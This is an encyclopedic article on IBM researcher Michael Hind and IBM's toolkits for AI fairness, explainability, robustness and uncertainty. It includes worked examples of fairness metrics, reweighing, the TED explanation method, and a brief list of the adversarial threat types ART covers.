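# Michael Hind and IBM's open-source toolkits for trustworthy AI

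## Michael Hind, IBM's "pillars of trust" and who built which toolkit

Michael Hind is a computer scientist at IBM Research who works on the governance and transparency of AI systems. He co-authored two free software libraries, AI Fairness 360 (AIF360, 2018), for measuring and reducing bias in data and models, and AI Explainability 360 (AIX360, 2019), for explaining how a model reaches its decisions. IBM Research also released the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART, 2018), for testing and defending models against attack, and Uncertainty Quantification 360 (UQ360, 2021), for estimating how uncertain a model's predictions are. Hind did not co-author the papers on these last two. IBM presented the four libraries as supports for its "pillars of trust", the properties it thinks an AI system needs before people will rely on it.

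### From compilers to trusted AI

Hind spent most of his career outside AI. He took a doctorate at New York University in 1991, taught computer science at the State University of New York at New Paltz from 1992 to 1998, and then joined IBM, according to *The Jikes Research Virtual Machine project* (2005), which he co-wrote with Alpern, Augart and others. His field was compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions, and program analysis, which works out facts about a program without running it. Much of his early work dealt with pointer analysis, which means finding the memory locations a variable might refer to. *Michael Hind*, his page in the computer-science bibliography dblp, lists a 2001 paper titled "Pointer analysis: haven't we solved this problem yet?"

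At IBM, Hind joined Jalapeño, a project to build a Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. He worked on its optimizing compiler and on the system that decides which parts of a running program to optimize further. In 2000 he became manager of the group responsible for that work. IBM made the software open source on October 15, 2001, under the name Jikes Research Virtual Machine, and Hind posted the announcement to a newsgroup for compiler specialists eight days later (Hind 2001, *Jikes RVM*). He shared a 2012 software award for the work from SIGPLAN, the main professional body for programming-language research, according to a speaker biography from the conference organizer O'Reilly (2019).

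The 2005 paper is about Jikes users as much as code. Most open-source users never look inside a program, but Jikes users were mainly professors and graduate students who modified the system to try out their own ideas. They therefore needed documentation of its internals and could tolerate a difficult installation. Alpern and colleagues also complained that most of these researchers kept their modified code to themselves, probably because tenure committees and conference program committees gave them no explicit credit for publishing it. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018) took on a similar task in *AI Fairness 360* (AIF360), which offered fairness researchers a common framework for sharing and comparing algorithms. Hind is an author of both papers. No source ties the design of AIF360 to the earlier project, and AIF360 was also meant for users in industry. But Hind had already seen a research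 group try to turn its prototype into shared infrastructure.

His AI papers in dblp begin in 2018, with work on teaching models to give explanations and on diagnosing melanoma from skin images. The fairness and explainability toolkits followed, along with a long series of papers on documenting AI systems. In 2024 and 2025 he co-wrote papers on detectors for unsafe language-model output and on classifying AI risks.

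### Models, training data and toolkits

A machine-learning model turns inputs into predictions, using internal settings that a computer adjusts by working through examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. It collects training data, in this case records of past borrowers' income, debts, length of employment, and whether they repaid. Repayment is the label, and the other columns are the features. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels reasonably well, and the bank then applies the model to people whose outcome nobody yet knows.

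Ghosh, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification 360*, divide the process into collecting data, cleaning it, choosing a type of model, choosing a learning algorithm, and making predictions. Something can go wrong at every step. If loan officers once turned down good applicants from one neighborhood, the records contain few repaid loans from there, and the model may learn to turn down such applicants at every branch. High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because a model can closely match biased records.

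An open-source toolkit is a package of code that anyone may download, read, change and build into other software. A data scientist at the bank can call a function from AIF360 to compare approval rates between two groups instead of writing the code. IBM wrote all four toolkits for Python, the usual language of machine learning, and added tutorials and worked examples. The licenses are permissive (Apache 2.0 for AIF360, MIT for ART), so companies can use the code in commercial products.

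### The pillars and their revisions

Aleksandra Mojsilovic, then head of AI foundations at IBM Research, set out the pillars in an August 2018 blog post. According to VentureBeat, the four pillars were fairness, robustness, explainability and lineage. A fair system does not contribute to the unfair treatment of particular groups. A robust one withstands attack and manipulation, and an explainable one makes decisions that researchers and developers can understand. Lineage is the documented history of a system's development, deployment and maintenance, kept for later audits.

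She argued that they should be treated together because trust "can't be built on one pillar alone". People will not trust a fair system that an attacker can subvert, she wrote, or a secure one whose output they cannot understand. The claim that people need every pillar before they will trust a system is a prediction about their behavior, and the pillar metaphor illustrates it but is not evidence for it.

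IBM staff then gave talks that paired each pillar with a question and a piece of software. Groenendijk, in *Trusted AI*, a 2019 slide deck, paired "Did anyone tamper with it?" with ART, "Is it fair?" with AIF360 and "Is it easy to understand?" with AIX360. For lineage, the question was "Is it accountable?", and the words "In the works!" appeared in place of a toolkit. By November 2020 Bellamy, in *Fair AI in Practice*, had renamed this pillar transparency and paired it with AI FactSheets.

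A FactSheet is a document in which the maker of an AI service reports what it is for, how well it performs, how it was tested and where it came from. Arnold, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, took the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, which manufacturers in many industries publish about a product's safety and testing, often without being legally required to. Hind submitted the first version of the paper on August 22, 2018. The questions cover training data, algorithms, test results, checks for bias and robustness, intended uses and retraining, and Mojsilovic compared the result to a nutrition label. FactSheets suit lineage because they record a model's history, which can't be fully recovered from the finished model. However, completing one is voluntary, and suppliers report on themselves. In 2021 Dobrin and Montgomery, IBM's chief AI officer and chief privacy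 officer, announced that FactSheets would soon be part of the company's Cloud Pak for Data product.

Replacing lineage with transparency changed the meaning as well as the name. Lineage is about a system's past, whereas in IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI*, a later guide built around a mortgage-approval model, transparency means documenting all the other assessments and presenting them to the people concerned. The rest of the list also changed, with Dobrin and Montgomery naming five focus areas: explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy.

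Accounts of the pillars differ on where uncertainty belongs. Ghosh and colleagues wrote of its links to "other pillars", which suggests that they counted it as one. Varshney (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, put it beside testing on his map of IBM's work and remarked that all elements of trust should come with error bars. On that view, every other measurement should come with an estimate of its uncertainty. A fairness score from a few hundred records, for example, could be far off, and a reader needs to know how far. Dobrin and Montgomery left uncertainty out of their five pillars. The list is too unstable to be a strong theory of what trust consists of, so the pillars are best read as a way of organizing a research program and explaining it to customers.

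### Who wrote which toolkit

The toolkits have differing author lists, although their shared "360" branding makes them look like the work of one team. IBM's slides sometimes call ART "Adversarial Robustness 360" to match.

ART came first. Groenendijk links to an IBM post about it from April 2018, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), its technical description, was first published that July, three months before the AIF360 paper. Six of the ART paper's twelve authors were at IBM Research in Ireland, and a seventh had been an intern there. None of them co-wrote the main paper for any of the other three toolkits.

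Many of the same people worked on AIF360 and AIX360. The AIF360 paper has eighteen authors, including Hind, from IBM laboratories in Yorktown Heights, New Delhi and Bangalore. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced AIX360, has twenty, again including Hind. Both papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who contributed most. UQ360 has seven authors, who declared equal contributions. Hind is not one of them, but five had worked on AIF360 or AIX360.

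| Toolkit | Year | Pillar | Paper | Hind's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 2018 | Robustness | Nicolae and colleagues, 12 authors | None documented |
| AIF360 | 2018 | Fairness | Bellamy and colleagues, 18 authors | Co-author |
| AIX360 | 2019 | Explainability | Arya and colleagues, 20 authors | Co-author |
| UQ360 | 2021 | Not in the 2018 list; beside testing in 2021 | Ghosh and colleagues, 7 authors | None documented |

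Author lists can miss people who managed, advised or wrote code, so other records matter too. IBM's short biography, *Michael Hind*, includes AIF360, AIX360 and the commercial AI FactSheets among the projects he launched with colleagues, but doesn't mention ART or UQ360. On UQ360's code page, IBM asks users to cite the same seven authors. dblp has no ART or UQ360 paper under Hind's name.

Hind has looser connections to both toolkits. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) cites them, and in 2024 Hind was one of many co-authors of a paper on language-model detectors, along with Ambrish Rawat of the ART paper and Soumya Ghosh of the UQ360 paper. Neither connection shows that he helped build the toolkits. He may have given informal, unrecorded help, but there is no documented basis for crediting him with either one.

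### Testing the link between fairness and trust

Hind helped test one of the assumptions behind the pillars, that people trust an AI system less if it is unfair. *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (Draws, Szlávik and colleagues, 2021) reports a June 2019 online experiment about an imaginary banking app, the "AI Advisor", that recommends savings and investments. "Disparate impact" here means that the app benefits one group more than another.

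All participants first read that customers who used the app saw their balance grow by 20% a year, against 10% for non-users. They rated how much they trusted the app to make correct recommendations and how much they would personally benefit, and said whether they would use it. They then saw the figures split by sex, in one of four randomly assigned versions, and answered again. In every version, users averaged 20% growth overall and non-users of either sex gained 10%.

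| Version | Gain for men using the app | Gain for women using the app | Participants who switched from "yes, I would use it" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 20% | 20% | 1 of 124 |
| Little bias | 25% | 15% | 9 of 121 |
| Strong bias | 30% | 10% | 23 of 121 |
| Extreme bias | 35% | 5% | 16 of 122 |

Draws and colleagues analyzed 489 participants, 238 men and 251 women, after excluding people who had answered too quickly, too slowly or too briefly, and five who gave no binary gender. Trust differed across the versions (p < 0.001), but in pairwise comparisons only the difference between the control and the extreme version was statistically significant. Willingness to use the app also fell, though more people gave up on the app under strong bias than under extreme bias. Even in the extreme version, 105 of 122 participants kept their original answer.

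More surprisingly, the experiment found no significant difference between men and women in lost trust (p = 0.096), although the researchers had expected winners and losers to react differently. Women's sense of personal benefit dropped as the figures turned against them, while men's did not change. In a separate Bayesian analysis, a model in which both sexes lost trust equally explained the data roughly four times better than one that let them differ, which is moderate support for equal loss but well short of proof. Men may have objected to the unfairness itself or felt loyalty to women they know, but the design cannot separate these motives.

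Draws and colleagues list further limits. They studied one kind of bias in one kind of product, and the bias always disadvantaged women, so the result may not apply to racial bias, to medical advice or to an app that favors women. The participants judged a fictional service and had none of their own money at stake. A partnership whose members include IBM and ING Bank supported the research.

The wording of the trust question is also a problem, because it was about correct recommendations. In the extreme version, women who follow the app end up worse off than women who ignore it. Participants who lowered their rating may have been reacting to the injustice, or may have concluded that the app gives half its customers bad advice. Only this version showed a significant loss of trust compared with the control, so the experiment cannot show how much of the loss comes from unfairness alone.

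Evidence of equal treatment didn't win people over either. In the control group, who learned that men and women gained the same, two people moved from "no" to "yes" and one moved the other way. They had been given no reason to suspect bias, so perhaps there was little trust to regain. The experiment supports the claim that severe unfairness reduces trust once people find out about it, which is narrower than the claim the pillars make. Here people found out only because someone had split the figures by sex, since the 20% average was the same in all four versions.

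## AI Fairness 360: measuring and reducing bias

In the banking-app experiment, people noticed the bias only because someone had split the gains by sex. AIF360 is software for splitting figures by group in this way and reducing any gaps. The first release contained 71 fairness metrics and nine bias mitigation algorithms. Other researchers had already published most of the algorithms, and the IBM team's main contribution was to make them work together in one package.

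### How the package works

Bellamy and colleagues list several earlier fairness libraries. Many could detect bias but not reduce it, and one, Aequitas, had a license that prohibited commercial use. A data scientist who wanted to compare methods had to collect them from separate projects and reconcile their formats.

AIF360 puts all data into a common dataset object that holds the features, the labels and the protected attributes, such as race or sex. Each algorithm takes in a dataset and returns a new one. The commands follow those of scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning. "Fit" learns from data, "transform" returns an altered dataset, and "predict" returns a model's decisions. Someone who knows scikit-learn can therefore swap one algorithm for another without rewriting the rest of the program. The software also keeps a simple form of lineage by recording which algorithm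 produced each new dataset and linking it to the previous version.

Within days of the release, an outside researcher offered to add his group's algorithm and told the team that the code was "very easy to follow". Bellamy and colleagues were encouraged, but they admitted they couldn't generalize from one user.

The package's first release could also explain a metric in words, but only by printing its name, definition, value and ideal value. For later releases, the team described a more useful method that would find where a gap between groups comes from. In a set of German credit records, for example, it would single out applicants aged 17 to 27 within the younger, unprivileged group.

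IBM built a web demonstration for people who don't program. In early mock-ups, users chose a dataset, one or two protected attributes and a metric, and even those familiar with AI found this overwhelming. In the final version, they only had to pick one of three datasets to see five metrics for two protected attributes, with colors marking which values counted as fair. They could then apply a mitigation algorithm and compare the results.

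### What the metrics measure

Suppose 100 people apply for loans, 60 from a privileged group and 40 from an unprivileged one. A bank's model approves 36 of the 60 and 12 of the 40, so the approval rates are 60% and 30%. Of the applicants who would repay a loan, 40 are privileged and 15 are unprivileged. The model approves 32 of those 40 and 12 of those 15, which is 80% in both groups. The other four privileged applicants it approves would default.

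| Metric | Calculation | Value if there is no gap | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Unprivileged group's approval rate minus privileged group's | 0 | −0.30 |
| Disparate impact | Unprivileged group's approval rate divided by privileged group's | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal opportunity difference | The same subtraction, counting only applicants who would repay | 0 | 0 |
| Average odds difference | Average of the gap among those who would repay and the gap among those who would default | 0 | −0.10 |

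The model is badly biased as measured by statistical parity but not biased at all as measured by equal opportunity. Which measure matters can't be decided by calculation. Someone who thinks past discrimination explains the lower repayment rate may want equal approval rates, while someone who thinks a lender is responsible only for how it treats creditworthy people will prefer equal opportunity. Measuring equal opportunity also requires information that a real bank lacks, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

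A famous dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, involved this kind of choice. The news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS falsely labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, defended it by a different standard, predictive parity, which requires a given prediction to be right equally often for each group. Researchers have since proved that no model can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, except in special cases. Bellamy and colleagues therefore included many metrics and left users to choose among them based on knowledge of the subject and a "worldview".

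The user also decides which group counts as privileged. When Bellamy and colleagues compared the sexes in their tests on the COMPAS data, they treated women as the privileged group because the favorable outcome was to not reoffend.

### Three places to intervene

AIF360 sorts its algorithms by the part of the process they change. Pre-processing algorithms change the training data. Reweighing, the example below, gives some records more influence than others.

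In-processing changes how the model learns. In adversarial debiasing, a second model, the adversary, learns to predict each person's protected attribute from the first model's predictions. Training rewards the first model for accuracy and penalizes it when the adversary predicts the attribute accurately. If the adversary does no better than chance, the first model's predictions carry no usable information about group membership.

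Post-processing changes a model's decisions without changing the model, which makes it the only option for a company that bought its model from someone else. Reject option classification, one post-processing method, changes decisions in the cases where the model is least certain. If a bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, the algorithm might approve unprivileged applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.6 and refuse privileged applicants in the same range. Two applicants who both score 0.55 would then get opposite decisions because of their group, which anti-discrimination law may forbid in some settings.

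### Reweighing, step by step

Suppose now that the 48 approvals came from loan officers, and that the bank wants to train a model on their decisions. Reweighing asks how many people would fall into each combination of group and decision if the two were unrelated. Privileged applicants make up 60% of the total and approvals 48%, so without any link between them 0.60 × 0.48 = 28.8% of applicants would be both privileged and approved. The real figure is 36%. Each of those records gets a weight below 1 to compensate:

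weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

| Group and decision | Actual number | Number expected with no link | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged, approved | 36 | 28.8 | 0.8 |
| Privileged, refused | 24 | 31.2 | 1.3 |
| Unprivileged, approved | 12 | 19.2 | 1.6 |
| Unprivileged, refused | 28 | 20.8 | about 0.743 |

The weighted approval rate is now 28.8 / 60 = 0.48 for the privileged group and 19.2 / 40 = 0.48 for the unprivileged group. The difference has gone from −0.30 to 0 and the ratio from 0.5 to 1. The recorded decisions haven't changed, but during training a mistake on an approved unprivileged applicant counts twice as much as a mistake on an approved privileged one.

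Reweighing balances the training data, but the model can still be unfair because it bases its predictions on features such as income, which reweighing doesn't change. If high earners are more likely to be approved and privileged applicants tend to earn more, the model can still learn to favor high earners, and so approve more of the privileged group. Reweighing also requires a learning method that can use weights, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on mitigation methods, points out. And the bank's future applicants may differ from its past ones.

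In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) measured bias before and after training on the Adult dataset, which contains US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Reweighing raised the disparate impact ratio in the data from 0.36 to exactly 1. They then trained a model on the weighted data and tried every cutoff from 0.01 to 0.99. The gaps between groups were smaller and varied less across cutoffs than those of a model trained on the original data, at similar accuracy. Some bias remained, however, and the average odds difference still fluctuated with the cutoff.

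The same study tested learning fair representations, another of AIF360's pre-processing algorithms, which rewrites the data to hide the protected attribute. On the German Credit dataset, it turned all 1,000 people into good credit risks, although the original data had 700. The fairness scores were perfect because both groups now had identical rates and every gap was zero, but a model could no longer learn from the data to tell a good risk from a bad one.

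Equalizing rates can also leave some people worse off. In the reweighing example, the privileged group's approval rate falls from 60% to 48% as the other group's rises. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found the same pattern in models trained on tabular data, where all eight mitigation methods it covered tended to lower the privileged group's selection rate and raise the unprivileged group's. Whether that is a harm or a correction depends on whether the privileged group deserved its original rate, which the software also cannot determine.

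### How well the algorithms did

Bellamy and colleagues evaluated the nine algorithms on the Adult (45,222 records), German Credit (1,000) and COMPAS (6,167) datasets. They randomly split each dataset into training, validation and test portions 25 times, and reported the average and spread of the results.

On the Adult dataset, with race as the protected attribute, reweighing made predictions considerably fairer with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness a good deal, but it reduced accuracy significantly, and the team called the method "brittle". Two post-processing methods that aim to equalize error rates between groups changed very little. Results on COMPAS were more mixed, and those on the small German dataset varied widely from one split to the next. Fairness scores varied much more than accuracy across the Adult splits, so a fairness result from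 a single split may be mostly due to chance.

Newer results rank the methods differently. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested eight AIF360 algorithms on four datasets, repeating each experiment 20 times. Reject option classification and equalized odds post-processing gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. Equalized odds post-processing had been one of the two methods that made little difference in 2018. Reweighing was dependable but reduced accuracy somewhat. The disparate impact remover, which edits features so that their distributions match across groups, had almost no effect.

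However, they trained their models on an unusual kind of data, synthetic records with noise added to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Post-processing may do well on such data because it works on the model's output and doesn't have to learn a correction from noisy records. The 2026 ranking therefore doesn't refute the 2018 one, but it shows that no algorithm in the package is a safe default.

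Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found that narrowing one gap between groups can widen another. In matched comparisons, mitigation reduced the gap in favorable predictions 74% of the time. It reduced the accuracy gap only 40% of the time, and on average widened it.

All such rankings also call for caution because researchers have kept testing on the handful of ready-to-use datasets that came with AIF360. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that a 2023 comparison of seventeen mitigation methods used exactly the five datasets that ship with the toolkit. A method that does well on census income and COMPAS data may do much worse on a particular bank's loans.

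### The case to programmers, and what programmers did

In 2019 most of the same team, again including Hind, wrote an article for working programmers in the magazine *IEEE Software*. *Think Your Artificial Intelligence Software Is Fair?* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2019) countered the assumption that software must be more impartial than people with three examples: a language model that scored "I am a Jew" as negative, face-analysis software that made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, and a recruiting tool that its makers abandoned after years of work because it was biased against women. The team argued that machine learning always discriminates in the statistical sense, since its purpose is to sort people, but that this becomes objectionable when it systematically disadvantages certain groups.

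They wanted to make it easy for users to go "from raw data to a fair model". They also warned that fair decisions require more than an unbiased model, because someone must consider the context and resolve conflicts between the people affected. The article argues persuasively that programmers should check for bias, but it offers much less evidence that a programmer with a toolkit will do it well.

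In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) recruited practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Eleven completed the study. Each received records of about 650 Portuguese secondary-school students and built a model to decide who needed extra tutoring. In an hour-long interview, they then explored AIF360 and Fairlearn, a similar toolkit that Microsoft started, and applied one of the two toolkits to their model while thinking aloud.

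Nine of the eleven participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features. This is a well-known mistake, because other features can reveal the same information, and none of the seven checked for that. Seven participants had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction because the toolkits supported it better. Most then copied code from the tutorials. Only one thought through what a particular choice of metric or sensitive feature would imply.

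The scikit-learn design also had less effect than IBM might have hoped. The eight participants who remarked on a toolkit's resemblance to scikit-learn were describing Fairlearn. Participants praised AIF360 for other things, including its organized code and its overview of the research, which one participant wanted to use to learn the field. Similarly, in the online survey that Deng and colleagues ran alongside the interviews, 32 of 39 respondents said they would explore a toolkit to learn fairness concepts. Only five of 31 said their organization had a defined process for dealing with fairness.

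A study of eleven people using two toolkits for the first time, under time pressure, can't show how experienced users work with AIF360, but a larger study had similar findings. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) examined 204 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used at least one of thirteen fairness libraries, along with 4,212 posts from the libraries' own discussion pages. AIF360 was the most popular of the thirteen by GitHub stars, which work much like bookmarks. AIF360 made the calculations easy, but users of the libraries generally lacked the expertise to apply them effectively or check the results, and they struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own case.

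### The four-fifths rule

Users who don't know what to calculate are also likely to want a threshold for fairness. AIF360's teaching materials gave one for disparate impact, a ratio of at least 0.8. The tutorial on medical spending described a ratio within about 20% of equality as "typically desired for classifier predictions to be fair".

The number comes from US employment regulation. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group, federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of discrimination under the four-fifths rule. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) object that software developers turned this rule of thumb for regulators into a definition of unlawful discrimination, then applied it to lending, medicine and anything else with a yes-or-no outcome.

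According to Watkins and colleagues, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. A plaintiff must first choose the right population for comparison, and that choice can decide the case. If women say that a fire service in Brooklyn discriminates in hiring, the comparison might be with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The plaintiff must then use a suitable test of statistical significance and show that the employer's practice caused the disparity. Even then, the employer can answer that the practice serves a business need, and the two sides may go on to argue about whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

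A court would want more than the ratio, which doesn't account for chance. If a bank approves three of six privileged applicants and one of four unprivileged ones, the ratio is 0.5, but chance could easily produce that result. If it approves 50% of 10,000 privileged applicants and 45% of 10,000 unprivileged ones, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, but chance almost certainly can't explain the gap. The ratio also depends on which outcome is counted, as Watkins and colleagues note. Approval rates of 99% and 90% give a passing ratio of 0.91, although the bank refuses the second group ten times as often.

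The criticism is right about the law, and it applies to the name "disparate impact" as much as to the threshold, since the name can lead users to think they have run a legal test. The ratio is still useful, because a value of 0.5 is a good reason to investigate, as long as nobody takes a value of 0.81 as proof that there is no problem.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had proposed to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended bias in hiring. If the guidelines change, programmers who have copied a threshold into their own code will have to update it themselves.

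Bellamy and colleagues wrote in 2018 that their metrics and algorithms "clearly do not capture the full scope of fairness in all situations". For example, the metrics cover who receives benefits such as loans and jobs, but not whether people get compensation for harm. This caveat is in the conclusion of a research paper, while the 0.8 threshold was in the demonstration and a tutorial, and the practitioners in the 2022 study copied from tutorials. Watkins and colleagues found that a data scientist using Fairlearn, which suggests no threshold, had looked one up in AIF360 and adopted the 80% rule.

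## The toolkits for explanation, robustness and uncertainty

AIF360 compares how a model treats different groups. A bank also has to tell applicants why it refused them, and it needs to know whether someone could trick the model and when its predictions are unreliable. IBM built AIX360, ART and UQ360, respectively, for these problems. Of the three, Hind co-authored only AIX360, and he led the work on TED, one of its methods.

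### AIX360: different explanations for different people

Arya and colleagues built AIX360 on the premise that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. A doctor checking an AI diagnosis may want to see similar past patients. Someone refused a loan wants to know the main reasons and roughly what would change the decision, while a regulator cares about how the model behaves overall.

The team turned this premise into a taxonomy in the form of a small decision tree, where each answer narrows the choice of method. One question is whether the person wants to understand the data or the model. Another is whether the explanation should be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the whole model. A third is whether people can read the model directly or need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. For a bank, the tree gives these results:

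| Person | What they want to know | Type of explanation | Method in AIX360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Is the recommendation for this applicant sound? | Local, post-hoc, using examples | ProtoDash, which finds similar past applicants |
| Refused applicant | What could I change? | Local, post-hoc, using features | Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) |
| Bank executive | Does the model generally behave sensibly? | Global, post-hoc, using a simpler model | ProfWeight, which uses a complex model to improve a simple one |

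CEM looks for the smallest set of feature values sufficient to keep the decision the same, and for small additions that would reverse it. For example, it might find that a slightly longer credit history would have turned a loan refusal into an approval. This finding describes the model but isn't necessarily good advice, since the applicant may be unable to make the change, or may make it without becoming more likely to repay.

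Some branches of the tree end in a question mark because the toolkit had no method for them. The toolkit also concentrates on static explanations, which don't let people ask follow-up questions.

AIX360 includes two measures of how good an explanation is. One of them, faithfulness, applies to explanations that rank features by importance. It neutralizes the features one at a time and tracks the model's confidence, which should fall most for the top-ranked features if the ranking is right. This tests whether the explanation fits the model, but not whether a loan applicant can understand it. Arya and colleagues acknowledge that evaluation by people is the usual gold standard.

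### TED: teaching a model to give reasons

Most methods in AIX360 try to make a model's workings understandable. TED, short for Teaching Explanations for Decisions, instead starts from the reasons people give. In *TED*, Hind, Wei and colleagues (2018) compare the method to training a new loan officer. A supervisor goes through past applications, says which to approve or reject, and gives reasons such as "insufficient salary". The new officer later decides alone and gives the same sorts of reasons.

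TED therefore needs training data with a reason attached to each decision. The simplest version treats each pair of decision and reason as one class:

| Applicant | Decision | Reason | Combined class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Good income, low debt | A1 |
| 2 | Refuse | Insufficient salary | R1 |
| 3 | Refuse | Too much existing debt | R2 |
| 4 | Refuse | Too much existing debt | R2 |

An ordinary classification algorithm then learns, without modification, to predict the combined class from applicants' features. If it predicts R2 for a new applicant, the software splits the answer back into "refuse" and "too much existing debt".

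TED uses only the reasons supplied in its training data, so a bank can list in advance every reason the system might give for refusing a loan. The reasons can also be written in terms that people in the job use, such as "loan information is not trustworthy", even if no single input feature corresponds to them.

The drawback is that a TED explanation doesn't show how the model reached its decision. Hind and colleagues say plainly that they aim to replicate a person's reasoning, not to probe the model's. A model could refuse people loans largely because of where they live and still output "too much existing debt", if the two were correlated in the training data. Asking for reasons may expose bias, as the team suggests, because biased decisions are harder to justify. But a prejudiced loan officer can also write down a respectable reason, and TED would learn to repeat it.

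Hind and colleagues tested the method on tic-tac-toe and on about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit. For tic-tac-toe, they labeled 4,520 board positions with a preferred move and one of four reasons, such as blocking the opponent. A neural network trained on the moves alone chose correctly 96.5% of the time. When trained on the reasons as well, it chose the right move 97.4% of the time and gave the right reason 96.3% of the time. On the credit data, accuracy was 99.6% for decisions and 99.4% for reasons.

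The credit figures are less impressive than they look. The reasons came from two simple rules that predict actual repayment with only 72% accuracy, and the team changed the repayment labels to match the rules. The experiment therefore shows that TED can recover simple rules from data altered to fit them, and the team warned that the accuracies might be artificially high.

### Who supplies the reasons?

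Few datasets include reasons for their labels, so someone has to write those reasons. In *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions*, Hind, Wei and Zhang (2020) call this a significant drawback, but they cite earlier research in which people who were already labeling data could add reasons with negligible extra effort. Adding reasons to old records is harder because, for example, it is difficult to tell from a loan application alone why the borrower later defaulted.

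To reduce the work, they trained a model on the records that had reasons and used it to supply reasons for the rest. With reasons for only 10% of the training records, accuracy fell only slightly for three of the four learning algorithms they tried, and the fourth was unstable throughout. When they added random variation to imitate loan officers who disagree about, say, what counts as high debt, accuracy declined gradually.

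But the reasons again came from rules, some written by one of the researchers, who had 17 years' experience as a manager. The three researchers note that logical rules may not take many examples to learn. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching AI to Explain its Decisions Using Embeddings and Multi-Task Learning*, tried other versions of TED on chemical odors and skin cancer, also with artificially created reasons. None of these experiments shows how TED performs on reasons that working professionals wrote case by case.

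TED is part of AIX360. The toolkit contains the combined-class version, according to the 2020 paper, and it still included TED in 2021. The team had no suitable real data to offer with TED, so the toolkit includes 10,000 invented employee records. Twenty-five rules determine which employees might leave and for what reasons, such as uncompetitive pay.

### Evidence that people used AIX360

*AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), which Hind again co-authored, reviews the toolkit's first two years. In one case, a chip manufacturer wanted to predict quality during etching with a model its engineers could read. ProfWeight improved the performance of a small decision tree by about 13%. The tree identified certain pressures, acid concentrations and the time since the last cleaning as predictors of quality. After an engineer began controlling some of these more tightly, the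 number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%, in an industry where a 1% gain can be worth billions of dollars.

In another case, a corporation's IT division used a model to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The model was almost 95% accurate, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Experts found about 80% of CEM's explanations of those mistakes reasonable, compared with 40% for the previous method.

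A financial institution also asked the team to train its data scientists, and drew up four questions for explanations to answer. AIX360 had a method for each. However, Arya and colleagues say that the toolkit had inspired some of the questions, so the match is weak evidence that the toolkit covers what companies independently want to know.

The review also counts a first prize in a 2018 competition run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. The winning model had just two rules with three conditions each and was 72% accurate, while the most accurate model reached about 74%. The win is good evidence for the rule-learning algorithm now in AIX360, but it predates the toolkit's release in August 2019.

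By September 9, 2021, AIX360 had 923 stars on GitHub and 26,218 downloads from the Python Package Index. Downloads can include repeated and automated installations, so they don't show how many people used it. The toolkit's makers reported the case studies, did much of the work in them, and left most of the organizations unnamed. The studies show that IBM's researchers could get useful results with these methods, but give little evidence of what outsiders achieved without their help.

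AIX360 was designed for models that classify things or predict numbers. IBM later released a separate toolkit for large language models. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as explaining a model's output in terms of the prompt. Three people who had worked on AIX360 co-wrote the paper, but Hind did not.

### ART: attacks and robustness

IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists the threats that ART covers:

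- **Evasion:** changing an input so that the model behaves differently.
- **Poisoning:** tampering with training data to control the model.
- **Extraction:** stealing a model by sending it queries.
- **Inference:** using a model to uncover private information about its training data.

The goal in defending against evasion is robustness. A model is robust at a given input, for changes up to size ε, if its output stays correct under every change within that limit.

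Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula 2x − y − 0.5, where x is scaled income and y is scaled debt, and approves anyone with a positive score. An applicant at (1, 1) scores 0.5, and approval is the correct decision. If each input can move by up to 0.2, then in the worst case x falls to 0.8 and y rises to 1.2. This lowers the score by 0.6 to −0.1, and the bank refuses the loan. Moving each input by ε can lower the score by at most 3ε, so changes smaller than 0.5 / 3, or about 0.167, cannot flip the decision.

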